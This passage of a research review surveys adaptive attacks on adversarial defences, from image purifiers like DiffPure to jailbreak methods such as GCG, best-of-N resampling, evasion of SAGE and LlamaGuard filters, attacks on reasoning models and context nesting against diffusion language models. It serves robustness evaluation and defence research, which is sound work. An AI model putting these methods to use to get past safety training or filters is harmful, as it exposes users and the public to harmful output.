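By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen of these defences and found a stronger attack on every one. They needed no new techniques, and in many cases obfuscated gradients were not the main problem. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the results.

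One defence combined several classifiers trained to make different errors. Its designers reported 48% accuracy under attacks of only ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a different kind of search lowered it to 0%. Another defence reached 57% accuracy because its code took logarithms in a numerically unstable way. Removing those operations and using a better loss and more restarts lowered its accuracy to below 5%.

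In other cases the attack had optimised the wrong objective. One detector flagged images whose classification changed too easily under random noise or was unusually confident. Its designers reported that it caught 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an image that gave the same raw class scores as an ordinary photo of something else. When they added EOT to this search, the detector caught none of the resulting images.

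The hardest case was a set of adversarially trained detectors whose designers, according to the audit, seemed to have done everything right. A better attack objective reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in the other. More steps and restarts then lowered it by only about one more point, so some of the remaining robustness may be real.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no fixed attack can settle whether a defence is robust, because someone can always build a weak defence that happens to stop that attack. The team completely broke two defences against which AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks, had only partial success.

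These audits prove that successful inputs existed for the defences they broke. They don't give the probability that the next defence will fail, because none sampled defences at random. Uesato and colleagues mostly chose defences they already suspected were weak. Tramèr and colleagues chose one example of each idea from papers at three leading conferences, although they published every result. Athalye and colleagues covered every eligible paper, but only from one conference in one year.

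### The dispute over diffusion purification

DiffPure, introduced in 2022, adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it over many steps, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. The designers reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, against attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8 levels.

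DiffPure's designers saved memory by using the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing every denoising step. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead differentiated through a "surrogate process" that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps. *ADBM* (2024) also judged the earlier tests insufficient and measured DiffPure with full gradients. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) used a form of checkpointing that keeps GPU memory use constant but roughly doubles the running time.

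| Gradient used against DiffPure | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 81% | Lee and Kim |
| BPDA | 86% | Du and colleagues |
| Adjoint method | 74% | Lee and Kim |
| Surrogate process | 47% | Lee and Kim |
| Full gradient | 41–46%, depending on the sampler | *ADBM* |
| Full gradient | 43% | Du and colleagues |

BPDA, which exposed many defences in 2018, was the weakest attack here. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that blurring and JPEG compression barely alter an image, so a stand-in that returns the image unchanged approximates them well. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the approximation fails.

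In 2023, attacks using the surrogate process exposed most of the vulnerability that earlier attacks had missed, and exact gradients have since lowered accuracy by only a few more points. Exact gradients made a much larger difference against a purifier that runs 1,500 steps of a different kind of generative model. Du and colleagues measured its accuracy at 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under exact gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) had attributed AutoAttack's failure on purifiers partly to vanishing and exploding gradients. The result at 1,500 steps suggests that a long chain does not always make the gradient useless, and that memory limits and poor approximations were a large part of the problem.

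Researchers also disagree about how to count successes, because a purifier can give a different result each time it processes the same image. Du and colleagues average the classifier's scores over 50 purifications. When they applied this rule to *DiffAttack*, robust accuracy was 62%, compared with the 47% originally reported. They attribute such differences to counting an attack as successful as soon as one random purification fails, which can overstate the attack's strength.

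Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, object that testing one random purification makes the defence look too strong, since an attacker can submit the same image again. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, make the same point and add that EOT can mislead the search by averaging gradients that point in different directions. Both counting rules are reasonable. Averaging the results measures how the defence typically responds, while counting an attack as successful if any attempt works measures the risk when the attacker may keep trying.

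Random failures also make robustness harder to measure. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weakened purifier with nine denoising steps and estimated worst-case robustness at 14.1%. The attack still took two days on two high-end processors. The purifier sometimes caused errors on images the classifier would otherwise have labelled correctly, so the attacker did not cause every error under attack.

*TARO* (2026), which presents a newer purifier, reports that a low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak* reduces the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%, while the newer purifier withstands the attack better. The attack makes broad, smooth changes and limits them by how similar the image looks, not by how much each colour value changes. The result therefore shows a serious weakness but does not refute the roughly 40% accuracy that DiffPure retains under the original limit on colour values.

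New purifiers are still published with approximate tests. *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim's procedure and calls the surrogate process the most precise approximation available. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) used exact gradients to test purifiers on images of web pages that AI agents read. Running the attack for longer on 20 pages lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for another, so the main attack was still improving against the second when it stopped. When pixel values could change by up to 128 levels, accuracy on ten pages was still 30% and 35%. Changes that large can turn a whole page grey, so either the agents could often guess the right action without seeing the page, or the search was still missing successful attacks.

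### How far the lesson carries to language models

An undefended image classifier's accuracy falls to about 0% under PGD. If accuracy stays at 60% after someone adds a defence, the defence has either made the classifier more robust or interfered with the attack. Language models have no such baseline, because GCG often fails even on undefended ones, so repairing the gradient might not be enough.

The remedies are also harder to apply to language models. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA works only on functions that are already almost differentiable, and a tool that either sends an email or doesn't is far from differentiable. EOT relies on the image not affecting the random draw, but a prompt changes the probability of every reply. An attacker who wants to average over replies therefore needs something like REINFORCE, which gives noisier gradient estimates. SPSA needs small changes to the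 input, which text doesn't allow.

The limits on the attacker also differ. Image audits found successful inputs within a tiny region around each photo, while someone attacking a chatbot can usually write whatever they like. That freedom makes it more likely that a successful input exists, but a single search covers a much smaller share of the possible inputs. The image audits are therefore a good reason to distrust a null result from one automated attack on a language model, though they don't show how many such results are wrong. Nasr and colleagues addressed that question more directly in 2025 by auditing defences for language models.

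## Experiments on sampled answers

An image classifier normally gives the same label every time it sees the same image, but an attacker who sends a chatbot the same prompt again may get a different reply. If each reply is harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful reply in N independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each sampled answer has a probability p = 0.02 of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in N = 100 independent samples is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. A single greedy reply may not reveal this risk.

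### Sampling more and optimizing less

Beyer and colleagues measured how much this matters for five existing attacks on four small open-weight models. The attacks were GCG, the REINFORCE version of GCG, AutoDAN (which evolves handcrafted templates with a genetic algorithm), BEAST (which samples candidate suffixes) and PAIR (in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request). Two of the models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, had only their makers' safety training. The other two had extra defences. One was a Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. The other was a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B, trained to go back to refusing after it has begun to comply.

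The team ran each attack on the first 100 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They saved the prompt from every step, sampled many replies to each prompt, and scored them with a judge model called StrongREJECT. They could then compare different ways to split a fixed amount of computation between improving the prompt and sampling replies.

One GCG step takes as much computation as sampling about 92 replies of 256 tokens, and a standard GCG run uses less than 0.01% of its computation to sample the single reply that decides the result. Shifting computation from the search to sampling raised the ASR by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation, or matched the standard attack with up to 100 times less. Sampling throughout the search worked about as well as sampling only at the end.

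The table shows the share of requests on which the attack succeeded when one reply was sampled and when 50 were. These figures do not control for the amount of computation used.

| Model | GCG, 1 reply | GCG, 50 replies | REINFORCE-GCG, 1 reply | REINFORCE-GCG, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% | 37% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% | 37% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 3% | 12% | 4% | 13% |
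| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 6% | 37% | 12% | 54% |

Under GCG, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 after one reply and less safe after 50. With 100 requests, each gap is only slightly more than one standard error, so the reversal could be chance. The REINFORCE results are clearer, because the two models tie at one reply and are 16 points apart at 50.

Across all the experiments, 16.4% of greedy replies and 14.1% of single random replies were harmful, a difference that was not statistically significant. Greedy replies were therefore not unusually safe, and standard tests underestimate the risk mainly because they check only one reply.

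Sampling more replies also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Two people checked 400 replies that StrongREJECT had marked as harmful. They agreed with 59% of its verdicts on greedy replies, and with 54% when it had flagged only one reply in a batch. Correcting for these errors lowers GCG's rates on Llama 3.1 8B to 25% with one reply and 62% with 50. But the correction appears to treat the judge's errors as independent. If the judge makes the same mistake on every reply to a particular request, 62% is still too high.

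The experiments also showed that some searches achieved little. Replies fell roughly into refusals, compliant but useless answers, and harmful answers. GCG turned refusals into compliance, but on most models it did not make the compliant replies more harmful. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved on their starting prompts. AutoDAN did well on Gemma and Llama 3.1 because its handcrafted templates already worked at the first step. A failed attack may therefore have searched ineffectively even if it ran for hundreds of steps. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by the computation an attacker needs to reach a 50% success rate, found a similar limit when it transferred GCG suffixes from one model to another. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off.

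Beyer and colleagues also tried an objective designed for repeated sampling. It makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible, rather than aiming for a target phrase, in the hope that some of the resulting replies will be harmful. After 250 steps on the deeply aligned Llama 2, this attack succeeded on 55% of requests with 50 replies but only 1% with one reply, which the usual test would have recorded as a null result.

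### When the attempts are not independent

The 87% in the opening example assumes that each attempt is sampled independently. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment of their own that broke this assumption. They sent the same encoded version of a request 100 times to a model that used greedy decoding (temperature 0) and a fixed random seed. Every response was genuine, so nothing looked wrong, but the 100 attempts amounted to one attempt repeated. They raised the temperature to 1 and reran everything. They now recommend counting the distinct replies, which made up 97–100% of the total in their main rerun experiments. Identical replies don't always indicate this problem, because a filter that blocks a request returns the same canned message each time.

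The calculation also fails if 2% is only an average over requests. If 2% of requests succeed every time and the rest never do, a hundred attempts per request still give an ASR of 2%. Real attacks usually fall between this case and one where every request has the same chance of success. For example, if the chances follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for probabilities) with α = 0.4 and β = 19.6, the average is again 2%, but about 52% of requests succeed within 100 attempts.

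Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this model to forecast the results of large attacks from small ones. They count the successes in n attempts per request, fit α to the counts and extrapolate:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)\approx 1-\big(1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If half the requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1^0.4 ≈ 80%. Their forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the better attack can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing the text of a request did worse than the ADV-LLM attack on one attempt, but better by the fifteenth.

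The method is less useful after a null result. If no attempt succeeds, the best-fitting success chance is zero, so the forecast is zero even if the tester made only a few attempts. Once some attempts have succeeded, the forecast always approaches 100% as N grows, because a beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, even those that the attack can never break.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts risk across many users. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted output, then uses the largest of these probabilities to predict the worst cases among the far larger number of queries the model will receive after release. This can reveal a risk before testing has produced a harmful reply. But the method assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, which doesn't hold when an attacker optimizes prompts.

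### A better objective or a better estimator

When Geisler and colleagues replaced GCG's fixed opening phrase with their REINFORCE objective, the attack success rate on 200 HarmBench requests rose from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B and from 63% to 87% on Gemma 1.1 7B. On Llama 3 with circuit breakers, it rose from 2% to 23%, and it reached 50% on a subset of requests when the search could start from the undefended model's harmful replies. All these figures come from one greedy reply per request.

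GCG uses its objective both to compute the gradient and to select the best candidate. Geisler and colleagues varied these two uses separately on Llama 3 8B. The old gradient worked well as long as they selected candidates with the new objective. With that selection, even random swaps, which use no gradient, beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. The new gradient also helped when they selected candidates with the old objective, but most of the gain seems to come from scoring candidates with a better objective.

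The REINFORCE estimator, which relies on random replies, probably contributed little. Adding one random reply to the usual target phrase left the ASR almost unchanged, at 36% compared with 35%. The large gains came from deliberately chosen replies. Including a harmful reply from earlier in the run raised the ASR from 34% to 56%, and adding the greedy reply raised it to 73%. The search excluded the random reply when choosing candidates, because it made the choice less stable. GCG scored low on this model mainly because its objective was poor, and a more accurate gradient for that objective would not have fixed this.

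Beyer and colleagues found a smaller advantage. With one reply, their REINFORCE attack beat GCG by between 1 and 12 points, and reached only 4% on the circuit-breaker model, where Geisler and colleagues had reported 23%. Beyer and colleagues ran half as many steps, used fewer requests and scored the results with a different judge. Geisler and colleagues scored the final replies with the same judge that had guided the search, so some of their successes may exploit that judge's errors. The difference in judges may not explain everything, though. Beyer and colleagues expected the REINFORCE attack to make compliant replies more harmful, but like GCG it mainly reduced refusals, even when they used StrongREJECT to guide the search.

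### Defences that act at random

Some defences add randomness on purpose. SmoothLLM makes randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses to them. SemanticSmooth paraphrases the prompt five times and takes a vote. A gradient attack on either has to average over the random changes, as EOT does for images. An attacker without gradients can resubmit the prompt to get a new set of copies.

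Suppose each of five copies independently gets past the model's safety training with probability 0.3. The probability that at least three do is 0.16, so taking a majority vote roughly halves the risk from a single attempt. But an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 97% chance of winning the majority in at least one of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth, but its internal judge received the original request instead of the encoded one, an advantage it would not have in practice. Their results for SAGE are more informative. SAGE adds instructions that make the model assess a request before answering it, in the same output. Because the model samples that output, its safety verdict can vary between attempts. On Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed encoding of the request got past SAGE in 4.7% of single attempts, but repeating it up to 100 times succeeded on 67 of 100 requests. When success required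 operationally useful detail, the count fell to 24 requests.

On Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, while LlamaGuard, a separate filter model, stopped 95.6%. If every request were equally vulnerable, 100 attempts per request would break about 18 of 100 requests under SAGE and 99 under LlamaGuard. The actual numbers were 12 and 10. LlamaGuard's result is consistent with a filter that always gives the same verdict for the same prompt, so its failures are concentrated in a few requests. SAGE's failures are rarer but more spread out, so an attacker gains more by retrying.

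To check whether the random verdict was responsible, Zhang and colleagues turned off sampling on four models. Relative to its starting level, the attack's success fell by 29 to 82 points more against SAGE than against the undefended models. For a defence whose verdict came from a separate model at temperature zero, the extra fall was at most 25 points. They recommend screening requests in a separate, deterministic step. This removes one source of luck for the attacker, but a deterministic filter can still fail when the prompt changes. On Llama-3.1-8B, varying the prompt raised the number of requests that got past a classifier from 13 to 57.

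### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before they answer. They sample those steps as well, so the answer depends on a long series of random draws. A search like GCG therefore has no fixed position for the opening phrase it targets, and must either target the start of the reasoning instead or assume what the reasoning will be.

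In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) argued that longer reasoning makes models more robust. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at different levels of reasoning effort, without training them against the attacks. One task was to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make the model give a wrong answer. Another was to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. In many of these settings, attack success fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

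Harmful requests were an exception, because an attacking language model usually needed only a few attempts to succeed at any level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguous rules, because the attacker often reworded a request until answering it no longer clearly broke the model's policy. They also had forty people attack o1-preview without knowing its reasoning level. A successful attack took 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with no steady rise in between. The testers still found 20 working prompts at every level, so more reasoning did not prevent attacks.

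#### Through the reasoning or around it

Only one of these attacks used gradients from the o1 models. It used soft tokens, which are embedding vectors that the attacker can set to any value, including values that match no real token. The team first sampled the model's reasoning on training problems, then optimized the soft tokens to maximize the probability of that reasoning followed by the attacker's answer.

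The gradient therefore passed only through reasoning that was fixed in advance. In the test, the model wrote new reasoning in response to the soft tokens, and this could differ from the samples. Longer reasoning leaves more room for such differences, so the attack may have weakened as the reasoning grew longer. Zaremba and colleagues were less confident that they had found the strongest attack when they limited the size of the vectors, because the limit made optimization harder. Without the limit, adding soft tokens quickly brought the success rate close to 100%. A REINFORCE attack could sample new reasoning at each step, but every sample would require a full run of reasoning.

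The other text attacks came from people, an attacking language model and long lists of misleading examples. They influenced the model only through its input, so missing gradients can't explain why they succeeded less often. The decline in their success on clear-cut tasks is therefore better evidence of robustness than the soft-token results. The evidence is still limited, because the attacking language model had at most 25 attempts.

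Longer reasoning did not protect every answer. At every requested reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops. They also found prompts that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack.

#### Replies and newer evidence

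Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 open-weight reasoning models. They set the length of the reasoning directly, by cutting it off or prompting the model to continue. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and the rate at which it protected a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning again made little difference on harmful requests.

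The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues looked for unwanted content in the reasoning itself. If every token has a small chance p of revealing a secret, the chance of a leak over L tokens is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L, the formula for repeated attempts with tokens in place of replies. On planted instructions, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this matters little if the attacker wants to control only the final answer. It matters more when a reader can copy secrets or harmful instructions from the reasoning, or when a model calls tools while it reasons. In a simulated test of tool use, the robustness of a Phi-4 reasoning model fell from 100% to about 87% as its token limit rose to 8,000.

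These results don't refute Zaremba and colleagues, who considered only the model's final output. Wu and colleagues also used simple attacks that did not adapt to the models, so the gains they report could shrink against a stronger attacker. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) may explain why results vary. In its experiments, extra reasoning helped more when the attacked inputs resembled the training data and when the model was already fairly robust. If so, reasoning would strengthen the defences a model already has and do little for a model that has none.

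Evidence from 2026 is also mixed. *Safety Paradox* (2026) tested several newer models at different levels of reasoning effort against one kind of jailbreak. More reasoning protected OpenAI's GPT models but had inconsistent or harmful effects on several others, and most models remained vulnerable at low effort. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) put nine reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most did significantly better than ordinary chat models, though misleading suggestions worked on all nine. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) changed the internal activations of two reasoning models and got extremely harmful answers from both. This attack needs access that ordinary users don't have, and the harmfulness scores may partly reflect how coherent and helpful the answers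 are.

The largest gap between a weak and a strong attack appears in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026). Fixed jailbreak templates succeeded on 12.2% of requests with GPT-OSS-20B and 30% with Phi-4-reasoning. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 94% and 97%. Tan and colleagues had measured an ASR of 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B with a small GCG search. The requests and judges differed, but a gap of 90 points makes it very likely that the GCG result mostly reflected a weak attack. Further training to keep the model's internal activations consistent under attack reduced the stronger attacker's success on GPT-OSS-20B to 1%.

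## Experiments on diffusion language models

GCG can calculate the probability of its target phrase exactly when a model writes from left to right, but it can only estimate that probability for a diffusion language model. Most published experiments on diffusion models use four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 (which adds preference training), Dream and MMaDA. Early gradient attacks on them mostly failed, and some researchers concluded that diffusion itself makes a model safer.

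### Masked denoising

A reply starts as a row of mask tokens, placeholders for text the model has not written yet. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the partly masked reply, including the text on both sides of each masked position, to calculate a probability for every possible token at that position. The program then fills all the masked positions, keeps some of the new tokens and masks the rest again. The basic version chooses which tokens to keep at random, but many implementations keep the most probable ones. Kept tokens normally stay until the end. In the experiments in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* (Yamabe and Sakuma, 2025), a reply has 128 tokens and takes 128 steps, so about one token becomes final at each step.

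The probability of a particular reply r therefore depends on the order in which its tokens become final. If the program keeps one token per step in a random order σ, the probability is an average over all orders:

$$p(r\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\prod_{k=1}^{L}p_\theta\big(r_{\sigma(k)}\mid x,\,r_{\sigma(1)},\dots,r_{\sigma(k-1)}\big)\right]$$

Here x is the prompt and L is the length of the reply. An autoregressive model generates tokens in only one order, but a diffusion model can generate a 20-token phrase in 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. If the program keeps the most probable tokens, the order also depends on the prompt, and a small change to the prompt can abruptly change the order.

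Attackers usually estimate a lower bound instead, the same quantity that developers use to train these models:

$$\log p(r\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{t,M}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in M}\log p_\theta\big(r_i\mid x,\,r_{\setminus M}\big)\right]$$

The program draws a masking rate t between 0 and 1, masks each token of the target text with probability t, and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the masked tokens. It then divides the sum by t to compensate for the smaller number of masked tokens at low rates. Individual draws can differ a lot. With a 20-token target, the model has to predict about two tokens from the prompt and the other 18 when t = 0.1, but about 18 tokens from the prompt and the other two when t = 0.9.

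LLaDA's developers recommend averaging 128 draws for a stable estimate, and each draw takes one pass through the model. At that rate, the 256,000 evaluations in an original GCG run would take about 33 million passes. Each evaluation would still give only a noisy estimate of a lower bound on the target phrase's probability, and the phrase is only a surrogate for harm.

### A small search with an erratic loss

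Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack on a Diffusion LLM*, tried GCG on LLaDA with very little computing power. They used the base version, which its developers had not trained to follow instructions, and 50 AdvBench requests that it had not answered harmfully. One attack swapped tokens within the request itself, for five steps with 25 candidates each. Another searched for a 20-token suffix, for 60 steps with 32 candidates each. The suffix search thus tested 1,920 candidates, less than 1% of the number in the original GCG experiments.

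The suffix searches mostly failed, but swapping tokens within the request worked substantially better. Attacks on the instruction-trained version were "overwhelmingly unsuccessful" and too slow to include in the final experiment.

The loss was erratic and predicted success poorly. Across ten versions of one request, it jumped from 24.63 to 117.47 and then fell to 27.18. Only one version produced a harmful answer, and its loss of 31.26 was the third-highest of the ten. A search that kept only the version with the lowest loss would have discarded it. Over all 50 requests, the token-swapping attack's success rate was 11 percentage points higher when counting any prompt found during the search than when counting only the final prompts.

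Random masks may not have caused most of the jumps in the loss. Neyroud and Corley also tried fewer than 128 draws per estimate and report, without giving figures, that the loss became no more volatile. Using a quarter of the draws should double the sampling error, so the loss should have become more volatile if that error were the main problem. The swaps themselves may have caused the jumps, since replacing one word of a request can change its meaning. The attacks also had such small budgets that their failures are little evidence of how robust LLaDA is.

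### Large gradients that point in different directions

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, compared each of two diffusion models with an autoregressive model of similar size. They tried to make the models answer trivia questions wrongly, so they did not test harmful behaviour. Their attack added a suffix of four or eight tokens, ran for 50 steps, and estimated the gradient from a single random mask at each step.

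| Model | Type | Accuracy without attack | Largest drop in accuracy | Average gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 0.185 | −0.02 | 2,100 |
| Llama-3-8B | Autoregressive | 0.545 | 0.44 | 427 |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 0.220 | 0.05 | 1,472 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Autoregressive | 0.400 | 0.25 | 1,627 |

The negative figure means LLaDA became slightly more accurate under attack. The diffusion models' gradients were as large or nearly as large as their partners', which rules out vanishing gradients. The loss rose steadily on the autoregressive models, as intended, but oscillated on the diffusion models. Yadav and colleagues attribute the oscillation to the random mask, because the gradient's direction varies greatly depending on which tokens are hidden.

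This kind of incoherence comes largely from how the gradient is estimated. The average loss over all masks is a fixed function of the prompt, and averaging 64 masks per step would reduce the noise in its gradient by a factor of eight. Under the study's published formula, one draw in five would mask none of the tokens in a four-token answer, so the loss and gradient from that mask would both be zero. Some oscillation would therefore appear even if the suffix never changed. Athalye and colleagues found the same problem in randomized image defences and solved it by averaging, although here the randomness comes from the attacker's own calculation.

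The drops in accuracy also exaggerate the contrast, although the diffusion models still did better. LLaDA answered only 18.5% of the questions correctly without attack, so it could not have lost 44 points. Llama-3 lost about 81% of its initial accuracy, Qwen2.5 63% and Dream 23%. These shares are approximate because the accuracies without attack come from a larger set of 200 questions, while the attack used 50.

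Yadav and colleagues claim resistance only to short gradient-based suffix attacks and say that longer suffixes, larger budgets and attacks designed for diffusion remain untested. They also tested 32 kinds and levels of ordinary noise, such as typing errors and missing words. LLaDA withstood noise better than Llama-3 in about 90% of these conditions, but Dream had no such advantage over Qwen2.5. They conclude that robustness to ordinary noise depends on a model's training rather than on diffusion.

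### A better objective for the same search

Yamabe and Sakuma tested directly whether the objective was holding GCG back. They compared two versions of GCG on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Both versions searched for a 20-token suffix for 500 steps, and GPT-4o judged the replies. One version estimated the probability of the harmful target text by sampling masks. The other used only the first denoising step, when every position is still masked:

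$$L_{\text{first}}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta\big(r_i\mid x,\ \text{all positions masked}\big)$$

This loss involves no random masks, so one pass gives its exact value and it is directly differentiable.

| Model | No attack | GCG with sampled masks | GCG with first-step loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 2.0% | 20.0% | 58.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 1.0% | 12.5% | 49.5% |
| MMaDA | 79.7% | 85.3% | 92.7% |

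The first-step version was also about 20 times faster, at 0.2 hours per request instead of more than four. Since the models, requests and judge were the same, LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 appeared robust to the sampled version mostly because that attack was weak.

The first step is a reasonable surrogate if each target token becomes at least as probable once other target tokens have been filled in. With random re-masking, every factor in the average over orders is then at least as large as the corresponding first-step probability, so the first-step probability is a lower bound on the true probability. The published inequality also divides the log-probability by the number of steps, which cannot be right in general. For two fair coin flips made in two steps, it would make the probability of a given result at least 1/2, but the correct value is 1/4. The error does not affect the attack, because a constant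 factor does not change which suffix is best.

A small change early in denoising can also have a large effect, which Yamabe and Sakuma call the priming vulnerability. To measure it, they overwrote the model's predictions at one step with a harmful reply and then let denoising continue. Overwriting at the first step left about one token of the harmful reply in place but raised LLaDA's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 17%. Overwriting at step 8 raised the rate to 69%, and at step 16 to 89%. A suffix that makes a few compliant tokens likely at the start can therefore influence the whole reply.

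Computing gradients through more of the denoising process does not necessarily strengthen an attack. *Re-Mask and Redirect* (Singh, 2026) added gradients through a relaxed version of the denoising chain to an attack that had worked without them, and the attack's success rate on LLaDA fell from 76.1% to 41.5%. However, the paper tested only perturbations that stayed the same at every step.

### The case for a "safety blessing"

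He, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* that diffusion models have real, built-in robustness, which they call a "safety blessing", to attacks designed for autoregressive models. GCG succeeded on 16% of JailbreakBench requests against LLaDA-1.5 and about 50% against Llama-3-8B. In the denoising runs they examined, early steps sometimes showed signs of agreement that later steps replaced with a refusal.

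They explain this with an assumption about each denoising step. Let D_t be the probability that the text at step t lies outside a set of safe texts, with steps counted down from T to 0. He and colleagues assume that every step reduces this probability by some factor:

$$D_{t-1}\le\alpha_t D_t,\qquad 0\le\alpha_t<1$$

If an attack acts at step t* and raises the probability to at most δ, multiplying these inequalities together gives their proposition:

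$$D_0\le\delta\prod_{t=1}^{t^*}\alpha_t$$

For example, if every α is 0.9 and 32 steps remain, even an attack with δ = 1 has at most a 3.4% chance of producing an unsafe reply. If every α is 0.99, the limit is 72%. The protection therefore depends on how far the α values are below one.

#### Problems with the assumption

He and colleagues estimated D by sampling texts at each denoising step and counting those without a refusal phrase from a fixed list. Under GCG, the estimate fell over the steps. But the early predictions are rough, so a reply that will end as a refusal may not yet contain a complete refusal phrase. The estimate could fall simply because these phrases become complete enough to match the list.

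The factors also depend on the attack. Their product was well below one for GCG and two gradient-free attacks on LLaDA-1.5, but stayed close to one for attacks that worked. The assumption therefore fits attacks that fail, but it cannot be used to predict whether a new attack will fail.

The priming experiments also suggest that the protection can be weak. When Yamabe and Sakuma overwrote LLaDA-1.5's predictions at step 8 of 128, 62% of the final replies were harmful. For the proposition to hold in this case, the factors over the remaining 120 steps would have to average at least 0.996, which would mean little correction per step. This is only a rough comparison, because the two papers judge safety differently.

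#### Problems with the comparison

GCG's 16% success rate on LLaDA-1.5 also comes from an unusual setup for a diffusion model. He and colleagues forced the model to fill in its reply strictly from left to right, to make the comparison with autoregressive models fair. The figure of about 50% for Llama-3-8B comes from another paper, so the experimental conditions may differ. In their main experiments, requests without any attack already succeeded 10% of the time on LLaDA-1.5, so GCG may have added only about six points. Such a small gain suggests an ineffective search. On the same model and the same 100 requests, GCG with the first-step loss reached 49.5%, almost exactly the rate that He and colleagues cite for Llama-3.

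Context nesting, a gradient-free attack that He and colleagues developed, did even better. It places the harmful request inside a larger, apparently harmless task, and it succeeded on 87% of requests with LLaDA-1.5. It needs neither the model's weights nor repeated attempts to improve the prompt. In a small manual test on Google's closed Gemini Diffusion, it produced unsafe output for five of ten requests. He and colleagues present these results as the limits of the blessing.

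Their stronger evidence for the blessing comes from three existing black-box attacks, which don't use gradients and succeeded less often on LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream than on GPT-4o. Missing gradients can't explain this difference, but the models also differ from GPT-4o in size, maker and safety training, so diffusion may not be the cause. MMaDA, which has had no safety training, answered about 80% of harmful requests in Yamabe and Sakuma's tests without any attack. Denoising can therefore reinforce refusals only in a model that has learned to refuse.

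A July 2026 hackathon study, *Inception in DiffusionGemma*, supports the same conclusion. It fixed the start of the reply to compliant text in Google's open DiffusionGemma and in two autoregressive Gemma models. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were both vulnerable, while the older Gemma 2 resisted much better. The study attributes the difference to safety training, but it used only 60 requests and ran each test once.

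### Attacks designed for diffusion

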